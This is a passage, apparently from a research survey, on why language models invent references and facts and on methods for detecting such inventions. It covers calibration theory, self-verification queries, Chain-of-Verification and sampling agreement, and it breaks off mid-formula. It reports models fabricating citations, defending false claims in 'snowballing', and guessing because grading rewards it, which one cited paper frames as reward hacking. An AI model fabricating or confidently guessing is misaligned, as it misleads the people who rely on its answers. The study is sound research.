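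This kind of calibration concerns how often the model generates a statement, not how confident it is that the statement is true. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that invents items and gives each an accurate, low confidence score. Kalai and Vempala cite research in which models could identify their own hallucinations, and consider it consistent with their result.

Miao and Kearns tested the relation in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using simple models that predict each word from the few before it. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the rate could stay below the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, increased miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination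 rate.

The theorem does not explain most invented references. Kalai and Vempala point out that a publication usually appears in several places, because authors list it on their websites and indexes compete to be complete. Only very recent papers are likely to appear just once. They suggest that models may instead lack the capacity to store so many titles. Xu and colleagues found that errors rise steeply for recent papers. This could be because rarely seen works are harder to recall, or because the works were missing from the training data.

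For a biography, the theory gives a clearer reason to expect a mixture. A version of the theorem sets a separate limit for each type of fact. An actor's profession may appear on thousands of pages and the name of their primary school on only one, so a single answer can combine types with very different error rates. But this is an extrapolation from a proof about documents with one fact each, generated without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala list this among the limitations of their work and say that including several facts in a document might make hallucination less likely.

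### Recognising valid answers and generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They relate generation to a yes-or-no task: deciding whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and the other half are picked at random from the set of plausible errors, E. The language model serves as the classifier. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, the statement counts as valid. In the version without prompts, the result is:

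generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the probability those statements have in the training data. Standard training to predict text tends to keep δ small.

The proof considers two kinds of classification mistake. The model generates each error that the classifier accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, and each valid statement that the classifier rejects with a probability of at most 1/|E|. Because δ is small, the model must give rejected statements about as much total probability as the training data does. The valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

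The 2024 limit is weak for birthdays, which the extended theory covers better. Each birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the term with the factor of 300 in the 2024 limit is about 0.82, and subtracting it almost always leaves no positive limit. In the new theorem for arbitrary facts, the corresponding term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays seen once, and δ is zero, the error rate is at least about 18%. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

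Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any false statement, so their result treats a list with one invented reference the same as a list with ten. They acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for such answers. If each entry were treated as a separate response, with the request and the earlier entries as its prompt, the general inequality would apply to entries. The theorem about facts seen once would still not apply, because it assumes that each prompt has a single correct answer, and a request for references has many.

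The inequality shows that poor classification implies errors in generation, but not that good classification guarantees accurate generation. The classifier also uses only the probability of the complete statement, so its failure would not rule out useful evidence elsewhere in the network. Its task differs from checking a list the model wrote, because its false statements are drawn at random from the set of errors, whereas the invented entries in a list are errors to which the model assigned enough probability to generate them.

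Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is avoidable. A system that answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, although it would not be calibrated in their sense. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that some baseline rate is unavoidable. The limits also apply most directly to models before post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants. GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Poorer calibration means a larger δ, which lowers the limit, so the theory alone does not imply that a finished chatbot must make errors at the same rate.

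### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate after post-training largely because of how developers evaluate them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever q is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* adds that rewarding length and confidence during training favours detailed inventions.

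"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns zero. If an answer has probability q of being correct, its expected score is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if q is greater than t. For a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

Applied to each entry, the same reasoning shows how the scoring rule affects the length of a list. Suppose a question has six correct entries, and the model has given four, of which three are right. Whether a fifth entry raises the expected score depends on the rule:

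| Scoring rule | A fifth entry helps if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Number of correct entries | 0% |
| F1 | 30% |
| Share of given entries that are correct | 75% |
| One point if right, minus nine if wrong | 90% |

For F1, the threshold is C/(M + N), which is half the current score. ListQA therefore penalises false entries only weakly. If the model's score on a question is 36% so far, adding another entry raises the expected score when that entry has more than an 18% chance of being right. Declining to answer scores zero, the same as a list of entirely false entries. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran name this lack of credit for abstention as a limitation.

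How much the incentive to guess contributes is uncertain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate them empirically. Its experiment compares requests about obscure real works with requests that have no correct answer. The model's ability to recall an answer is nearly the same in both cases, but the honest response differs. ListQA provides evidence for missing knowledge, because supplying the source page raised scores sharply under the same scoring rule. ListQA does not measure how many false entries a different rule would prevent, since its prompt always asks for at least three entries.

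## Whether a model recognises its inventions when questioned

The simplest way to get a confidence score for an item is to ask the model whether the item is true. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of the reply "True" as the P(True) score mentioned earlier. Some services return only the text of a reply and not its probability. A researcher can then ask the same question j times and use the share of replies that say yes:

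p_i = (number of "yes" replies about item i) / j

Asking a model whether a title it listed is real may draw out information that it did not use when it wrote the list. The model can reply "no", which it cannot do within a numbered list, and it processes the whole title before it answers. But the same network produces both the list and the answer, and some chatbots lean towards "yes" or "no" depending on how the question is worded.

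### Direct and indirect questions about a title

In 2023 Agrawal and colleagues tried this on references. They used the lists of five computer science titles described earlier, which they had sorted into real and fabricated by web search. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, all long superseded. Each model judged only the titles it had written.

One of the two kinds of question, the direct query, asked whether the cited paper exists. The first version asked only this, the second added that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also showed other references for comparison. The model answered each version ten times, and the score was the share of replies containing "yes".

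In an indirect query, researchers ask the model who wrote the paper. The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. The model named the authors three times in separate sessions. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and estimated how much the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The score was the average overlap, and a reply that named no authors counted as zero. For the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one session gave Mark Braverman and three co-authors, while another gave Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, so the overlap was zero. Agrawal and colleagues expected that it would be easier for a model to say "yes" to a fake title every time than to invent the same authors every time.

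GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles, the lowest rate of the six models. The best direct query separated its real titles from its fabricated ones with an AUC of 0.887, and the indirect query was nearly as accurate, at 0.878. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, the indirect query was more accurate. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the highest AUC for every model, so the two types of query partly offset each other's errors. Neither type worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models, and the results were worst for the smallest (7 billion parameters).

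These AUCs are pooled across lists. At most 1,200 of the roughly 249,000 pairs of a real and a fabricated GPT-4 title come from the same list of five, so the AUCs are weak evidence of how well the scores separate real from fabricated titles within a list.

### The false discovery curve

Someone compiling a bibliography cares less about the AUC than about what remains after filtering. Suppose a program keeps only the items that score at least τ. The false discovery rate is the share of the kept items that are fabricated:

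FDR(τ) = (fabricated items scoring at least τ) / (all items scoring at least τ)

A higher τ usually lowers this rate but also leaves fewer items. The false discovery curve plots the rate against the share of items kept, as τ varies.

Agrawal and colleagues print the indirect scores of 30 fabricated and 30 real GPT-4 titles, which they picked at random. These are enough to calculate a few points on the curve:

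| Titles kept | Real | Fabricated | Share kept | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 30 | 100% | 50% |
| Score above 0 | 28 | 4 | 53% | 12.5% |
| Score of at least 0.6 | 21 | 2 | 38% | 8.7% |
| Score of 1 | 19 | 1 | 33% | 5% |

Removing the titles on which GPT-4's three answers had nothing in common eliminates 26 of the 30 fabricated titles and only two real ones. Stricter thresholds remove several real titles for each additional fabricated one. With so few titles, the percentages are rough, and one of the "fabricated" titles, *Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy*, may be mislabelled, because the closest match found by hand has the same wording.

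The same first step removes more real titles for ChatGPT. It deletes eight of 30, including *Handbook of Imaging Materials*, and leaves seven fabricated ones, for a false discovery rate of 24%. A model can write the title of a real book without being able to name its authors, and the indirect query then misclassifies the book as invented.

### Invented titles that resemble real books

The opposite mistake occurs when a fake title resembles a real one and the model names the real book's authors. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the well-known textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. Every pair of answers agreed, so the invented title got a perfect score. For another invention, *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization*, GPT-4 named John W. Tukey,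 who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*, in two of three sessions. If the third answer shared no names with the other two, one pair in three agreed and the score was about 0.33.

The indirect query measures how strongly a title is associated with particular names. A strong association is good evidence of a real paper only if fake titles lack such associations. Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding questions about the year or venue, but this would probably not help with the operations research title, because the model could take those details from the real textbook too.

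Resemblance to a real title does not usually cause the mistake on its own. A manual search found a similar real title for 13 of the 30 fabricated GPT-4 titles, yet 11 of those scored zero. Two other fabricated titles scored 0.5 and 0.78, although the search found nothing similar. In those cases, GPT-4 may have named a likely author for the subject, a failure that Agrawal and colleagues also describe. Plausible titles, particularly those of surveys and book chapters, were also a problem for direct queries.

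### Checking the entries of a list one by one

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a model to correct its answers by questioning itself. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then writes a corrected answer. In the paper's example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answers Chicago, and the final list leaves her out.

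They compared three ways of answering the test questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one go, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so it sees neither the draft nor its other answers.

The main test used Llama 65B, an early 2023 model, and 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" A database supplied the correct names.

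| Method | Precision | True entries per answer | False entries per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Answering each checking question in a fresh prompt reduced the number of false entries by 73% and the number of true ones by 36%. These are net changes, because the final answer can include new names. Checking shortened the average list from between three and four entries to about one, and about two thirds of the remaining entries were still false. On 55 harder questions, such as one asking for endemic orchids of Vietnam, the same method raised precision from 0.12 to 0.22 and lost almost no true entries.

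The results support hiding the draft from the model during checking, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it could see the draft. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. On the harder lists, the factored version had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether it was right or wrong.

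They also report that only about 17% of the entries in the draft lists were correct, but that the model answered about 70% of the individual test questions correctly. The test questions are often easier because they go from a person to a city, and a biography usually gives a birthplace, while writing the list means going from a city to the people born there. Hillary Clinton is also a real person whom the list gave the wrong birthplace. An invented politician would have no birthplace for the model to recall, so the check would depend on the model admitting that it had no answer.

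In biographies, the factored version raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 63.7%. Adding a separate step to compare the draft with the new answers raised it to 71.4%. With this step, the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3, but the number of supported facts stayed at roughly nine, while unsupported ones fell from about seven to between three and four.

### False statements made to defend an earlier answer

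In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote yes-or-no questions designed to make a model commit to an answer too early. There were 500 questions for each of three tasks: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave reasons. When the first word was wrong, the reasons were wrong too. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and incorrectly gave 13 × 745 as its factorisation.

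The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session, for instance whether 13 divides the number. On average across the tasks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Prime numbers | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 68.6% | 74.3% |

Only the senator task requires the model to recall facts about the world, since the flight list is in the prompt and the factors can be worked out by arithmetic. GPT-4 recognised a smaller share of its errors on this task than on the other two. In one success, it had claimed that Senator John P. Hale of New Hampshire attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately it correctly named Bowdoin College. In one failure, it falsely claimed that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College, then confirmed this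 when asked and added that he graduated in 1917.

Every claim that counted toward the percentages was false, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study does not report how often the models rejected true claims of the same kind.

Snowballing also probably does not explain most fabricated references, because a model listing references does not have to justify one entry with another. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to reason step by step before answering, both got every senator question right, because they no longer began with a wrong answer that they then had to justify. Reasoning first would not supply a missing reference.

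### Newer models and the real references they reject

No published study appears to have fully repeated the 2023 reference experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, with each model questioned about its own lists. In the closest tests, researchers give newer models references from elsewhere and ask which are faulty. Unlike the snowballing study, these tests also measure how often a model rejects a real reference.

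*CiteAudit* has two test sets. The first contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 faulty ones that the researchers made by altering real records. The second comes from actual manuscripts and related sources, and contains 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones.

| Model | Altered set: faulty flagged | Altered set: real flagged | Manuscript set: faulty flagged | Manuscript set: real flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
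| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |

In the manuscript set, GPT-5.2 flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references, nearly half, and four out of five references it flagged were real. It flagged no real references in the altered set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed in the opposite direction, while Gemini 3 Pro flagged 75.2% of the faulty references in both sets and about one in seven real references. For a yes-or-no verdict, the AUC is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of real items accepted. GPT-5.2's AUC is 0.96 on the altered set and 0.65 on the manuscript set.

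These figures are an imperfect test of memory. The models had not written the references themselves, and a real paper with a wrong year or a missing author could count as faulty. It is also unclear whether the models searched the web. In follow-up trials through chat interfaces, the systems did not reliably search even when told to, and it was hard to trace where their evidence came from. The gap between 0% and 47.7% may reflect differences in search behaviour as well as in what the models remember.

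Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, ran a more controlled test in which models judged references without tools. One part used 341 journal references that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote in 2023 and Walters and Wilder checked by hand. All the real papers among them were old enough to have been in the newer models' training data. The last column of the table applies each model's error rates to a list of six real and four invented references.

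| Model | Invented works flagged | Real references flagged | Left in the list of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1% | 5.8% | 5.7 real, 0.2 invented |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.4% | 28.5% | 4.3 real, 0.1 invented |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.5% | 2.9% | 5.8 real, 2.6 invented |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 86.0% | 0.8 real, no invented |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well, although it declined to judge 15 of the references, which are excluded from the percentages. Qwen3-235B rejected almost all the references, and so identified every invented work.

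Subtler errors remained hard to find. GPT-5.1 flagged only 3 of the 12 references that gave a real work the wrong authors and 5 of the 13 that gave one the wrong title. Titles close to real ones were therefore still a problem three years after the operations research example. References written by GPT-4 were also harder to judge than those written by the older ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the faulty references from ChatGPT but only 58% of those from GPT-4, which invented fewer works and more often got details of real ones wrong.

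Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether a model recognises its own inventions. The researchers asked language models, mainly GPT-5.1, to write fictional references. GPT-5.1 later flagged 65.6% of the 90 in the main test set, compared with 84.6% of references made by altering single fields of real records. But inventing a title on request is different from inventing one when asked for real papers. An audit also found that another 23 of the supposedly fictional references matched real papers.

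Recent papers caused the most false alarms. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, rejected 41.1% of the real machine learning papers in the main test set, which come mostly from 2021 to 2023. It rejected 99.3% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, trained on data up to August 2025, rejected 56.8% of the 2025 papers. A "no" from these models often means only that the paper is unfamiliar to them.

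Kim and colleagues also gave three models the titles of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the authors and venue. This resembles an indirect query, but the researchers compared a single answer with the true author list. They counted a paper as recalled if the surnames in the answer and the true list overlapped by at least half.

| Model | Papers recalled | Papers rejected in a direct query |
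|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 13% |

Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the papers whose authors it could not recall. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the model avoids rejecting papers merely because they are unfamiliar. It may also have recognised some titles without recalling the authors, since the test sets only a lower bound on what it remembers. In either case, indirect querying would probably have led to the rejection of many real papers that the model accepted when asked directly.

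Scores from direct questions also depend on the wording. Across four versions of the prompt, the share of real references that each model rejected varied by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the models' ranking stayed much the same. When the prompt reminded GPT-5.1 that its training data had an end date, it stopped rejecting real papers from 2024 and 2025, but it answered "uncertain" for 94.4% of references from those years and 52.7% of older ones. Given the same reminder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 48.9% of the recent references and 8.7% of the older ones.

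The same model's behaviour can also change over time. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 7.2% of the real references in the main test set in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, when the researchers repeated the test through the same kind of hosted service. A threshold set using checked references may therefore be wrong a few months later.

### Whether recognition shows that the model had the knowledge

Agrawal and colleagues argued from their results that if a model can identify its own fabricated references, the cause of the fabrication may lie in how the model generates text rather than in its training or in what the network has stored. In closing, they said more cautiously that hallucination is "not entirely a problem of training" and that a different generation procedure could reduce it.

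The cautious version is well supported for GPT-4. Its answers to questions about the titles separated most real ones from most fabricated ones. The same network had written the list, so it held information that it had not used to keep fabricated titles out. A program that asked GPT-4 about each title before showing the list could have removed many of the fabricated ones.

GPT-4 may still not have known enough real papers to fill the list. Evidence that a title is fake lets a program delete it but doesn't supply a real one. Missing knowledge can explain why the model had no real paper to offer, and the way it generates text explains why it offered a fake one instead of stopping. The ListQA results described earlier fit this account, as do the Chain-of-Verification results on lists, where checking removed many false entries without raising the number of true ones.

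Another test by Dhuliawala and colleagues gives some evidence on the other side. It used 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. Checking raised Llama 65B's precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and its recall from 0.38 to 0.46, so the model held some correct answers that it had failed to give at first.

The high rejection rates for real references weaken the argument in another way. A model that rejects nearly every paper from 2025 will also reject nearly all of its own inventions dated 2025, even if it can't tell them apart. The 87% in the snowballing study has the same limitation. The GPT-4 reference result is stronger because an AUC also reflects errors on real titles. *CiteAudit* cannot overturn that result, since GPT-5.2 was judging other people's references and the search conditions were unclear. It does show that a later, more capable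 model does not necessarily answer direct questions reliably.

A model's ability to recognise a fact that it fails to produce may also depend on how often the fact appeared in training. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this with human memory, where people often recognise a name that they could not recall unaided. In its experiments with made-up facts, models were better at verifying facts than at generating them, but only within a certain range of exposure during training. It also cites earlier work that found no such advantage for Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. A plausible explanation is that a model can neither recall nor recognise a fact it has barely seen, and can do both for one it has seen very often. Questioning would then help most with references that a model has seen a moderate number of times, and least with the recent and obscure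 papers for which models invent the most.

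## Agreement across repeated answers

A researcher can have a model write the same list several times instead of questioning it about the items. An item the model learned in training should appear in most versions, unlike one it made up. This takes several times as much computing as a single answer but requires only the text of the answers.

### Scoring an item by how often it returns

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, set out the steps for long answers:

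1. The model answers the request. This first answer is the one to check.
2. The model answers the same request m more times, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ.
3. A language model splits the first answer into items.
4. For each item and each extra answer, a program estimates the probability that the answer entails the item, meaning that the item must be true if the answer is.
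5. The item's score is the average of these probabilities:

p_i = (1/m) Σ_(j=1 to m) P(answer j entails item i)

For a list of references, step 4 can be a search for the same title in the extra lists. The score is then the share of those lists that contain it.

The method assumes that correct answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) states this assumption formally. It is plausible because few words are likely at each step when a model recalls a real title, whereas an invented title depends on several random draws, so two runs seldom produce the same one. Indirect queries apply the same idea to a title's authors.

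Short answers can differ in wording but agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group sampled answers before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. If P(C_k) is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ_k P(C_k) × ln P(C_k)

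Semantic entropy is 0 when ten answers all have the same meaning, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True). The method can wrongly separate answers that differ only in detail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method treated these as disagreement.

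Farquhar and colleagues also checked 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. A language model turned each claim into questions, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. They used questions rather than comparing new versions of each sentence because one version might describe the person's family and the next their profession. This method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

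Bouchard and colleagues compared both approaches on biographies and on descriptions of mountains, nerves, chemical elements and scientific laws. They used five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ten extra answers per request. For each model and data set, the best method had a pooled AUC between 0.67 and 0.80. Plain entailment was always the best method or within 0.01 of it, while turning claims into questions reached 0.56 to 0.65. Using more than five extra answers barely improved the results.

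Removing the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised the share of true claims from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, this filter keeps about 45 true and 5 false ones, and removes 27 true and 23 false ones. The scores were poorly calibrated, with calibration errors rarely below 0.1, so they are better for ranking claims than as probabilities.

### Repeated references in Naser's audit

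Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested agreement on references. Ten models without web search listed papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Naser asked for at least eight papers and told the models to cite only those they were confident existed. One version of the prompt was for influential papers and another was for recent advances, and each model answered every prompt three times.

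A program looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three bibliographic databases. It scored each match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on authors and year. It counted any citation scoring below 80 as fabricated. By this rule, fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The older Claude Haiku 3.5 had a rate of 48.8%. Rates also varied by field, from 26.6% in artificial intelligence to 50.1% in structural engineering.

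References that came back were far more likely to be real:

| Where the reference appeared | Share matching a real work |
|---|---|
| One of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| At least two of the three runs | 88.9% |
| One model's answers only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three models | 91.8% |
| Four models | 92.1% |
| Five or more models | 97% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 95.6% for agreement among at least three models. This is compatible with the 91.8% figure if that figure refers to exactly three models, which fits the rest of the series.

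The matching rule probably exaggerates the large difference between repeated and one-off references. Of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. A second model with web search checked 75 references in this range and found 71 of them real. With a cutoff of 65, the fabrication rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. If a model words a real paper's title differently each time, the reference may therefore neither match the databases nor repeat.

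Some references may also have recurred because they were in the prompt. In another part of the audit, the models picked five papers from a supplied list. The 69,557 citations probably include these selections, since the overall hallucination rate of 41.7% is lower than the rates for both influential papers (55.0%) and recent ones (74.1%). It is unclear whether the counts of repeated references also include them.

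In Naser's study, models that were instructed not to cite anything gave 3,030 answers, none of which contained citations. This shows only that the models followed the instruction, and doesn't support Naser's further conclusion that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that a title is real when the models are unrelated, because models with similar training may share gaps and errors as well as knowledge. Most pairs of models shared 15% to 25% of the titles that either one listed, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54%.

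### A classifier that sees only the wording

Naser also trained a classifier to recognise fabricated references from their text alone. It used 27 features, such as the length of the title, the number of authors, the year and whether a DOI was present. The best version had an AUC of 0.876. When Naser trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth, the AUC averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

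The clearest differences were in the author lists. Only 5% of the fabricated references contained "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones, and the fabricated references named slightly fewer authors. Authors and year also made up 40% of the match score used to determine which references counted as real, so the classifier may have partly learned the matching rule. Well-known papers appear in many models' lists, so the training and test data probably shared some references even when the tested model was new.

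The classifier has no information about what a model remembers, so a score that is supposed to draw on the model's memory should have a higher AUC on the same references. Direct questioning of GPT-4 in 2023 gave an AUC similar to the classifier's, but on different references, and nobody appears to have compared the two methods on one set.

### Topics with many correct answers

Real items can also vary between answers. If a model knows 300 papers on a broad topic equally well and lists ten at random, each paper in that list has a 10/300 chance of appearing in a second list, and a 1 − (29/30)², or 6.6%, chance of appearing in at least one of two more lists. More than nine in ten papers in the first list would therefore appear in neither of the other two, even though all of them are real.

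The next table applies this to a list of six real and four invented references. A reference "returns" if it appears in at least one of two extra lists. The return rates for invented references, and those for the narrow topic, are illustrative assumptions.

| Topic | Real ones that return | Invented ones that return | Chance of being real if it returns | Chance of being real if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
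| Narrow | 80% | 5% | 96% | 24% |
| Broad | 6.6% | 0.5% | 95% | 58% |

Before any check, each reference has a 60% chance of being real. On the broad topic, that chance drops only to 58% if the title doesn't reappear when the model answers again. A repeated title is still good evidence that a paper exists, but a filter that keeps only repeated titles would delete nearly all the real references.

Actual models cite famous papers disproportionately often. In Naser's audit, the median confirmed reference had about 360 to 1,100 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in these fields have 50 to 100. Famous papers should therefore recur more often than in the example, and the real papers that the filter removes would mostly be obscure ones, which a reader is least likely to know already.

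Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using 12,000 questions that had one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asked for one person who had received a certain award between two given years, and a longer period allowed more answers. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B increased from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its average agreement score fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The agreement score had an AUC of 80.2% on questions with one answer and 75.3% on a mixture of all four kinds. Confidence fell much less for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, probably because it had learned fewer of the alternative answers.

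Other measures based on the model's output distribution have the same problem. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) points out that when N answers are equally valid, each can have a probability of only 1/N, even if the model knows them all. Asking the model to verify its answer is less sensitive to the number of alternatives. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, confidence from repeated true-or-false questions fell only from 79.3% to 75.5%. But this method's AUC on the mixture was 63.5%, well below that of agreement.

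Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, which raised the AUC on the mixture to 76.7%. The sum is a single score for the whole question, so it cannot show which entry in a list is invented.

Asking a separate question about each item can help if the question has only one right answer, as "Who wrote this paper?" usually does. Many claims cannot be turned into such a question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A model asked for her profession may answer "comedian" or "writer", which are also correct, while asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. They think this helps explain why the question method did poorly on single claims.

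### Errors that return every time

Agreement also fails when a model has learned an error firmly. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by whether they vary between samples and whether the model gives their tokens a high probability:

| | Answer varies | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift | Entrenched |
| Low token probability | Confabulation | Knotted |

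Agreement can detect the errors in the left column, and token probabilities can detect those in the bottom row. Neither can detect an entrenched error, so finding one requires outside evidence, such as the judgment of a model with different training data.

Chauhan tested this with 500 unanswerable questions, which the models usually answered with confident fabrications. The method classified 62.0% of Llama 3 8B's answers, 71.8% of GPT-4o's and 71.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's as entrenched. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the agreement measure required identical wording and was zero for every answer. It therefore could not separate stable answers from varying ones, and these two models' percentages are not evidence that their answers repeated. The evidence that agreement fails as a detector is stronger. The best of six agreement measures had an AUC of 0.499 for both GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.587 for Llama.

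In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated these errors by sampling 15 extra answers to each question from two sets of trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same wrong meaning. Across four models, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Values below 0.5 are expected because self-consistent errors agree perfectly, while some correct answers vary. P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed above 0.5 in every test, and classifiers that use hidden states did better than P(True).

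Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many that stayed the same each time. As models improve, checking for agreement may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Comparing different models catches some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. But unrelated models sometimes invent the same thing. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 coding requests each and collected the names of software packages (ready-made code that programmers install by name) from their answers. The models had 104 invented names in common. In an earlier test of 16 models by Spracklen and colleagues, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model.

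Package names are short and follow obvious patterns, so a model is more likely to invent the same package name twice than the same paper title and authors. The five models may also have produced the shared names in response to different requests. Topaz and colleagues found that models usually made up a new reference instead of repeating a fabricated one already in print, which is some evidence that firmly learned fake references are uncommon. A fake that combines a famous author with a stock title could still recur, as GPT-4's invented operations research textbook did, along with its authors.

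### Combining agreement with self-verification

In August 2026, Abbasli and colleagues published a method that uses both kinds of evidence. Each atomic claim receives the score

p_i = α × freq_i + (1 − α) × ver_i

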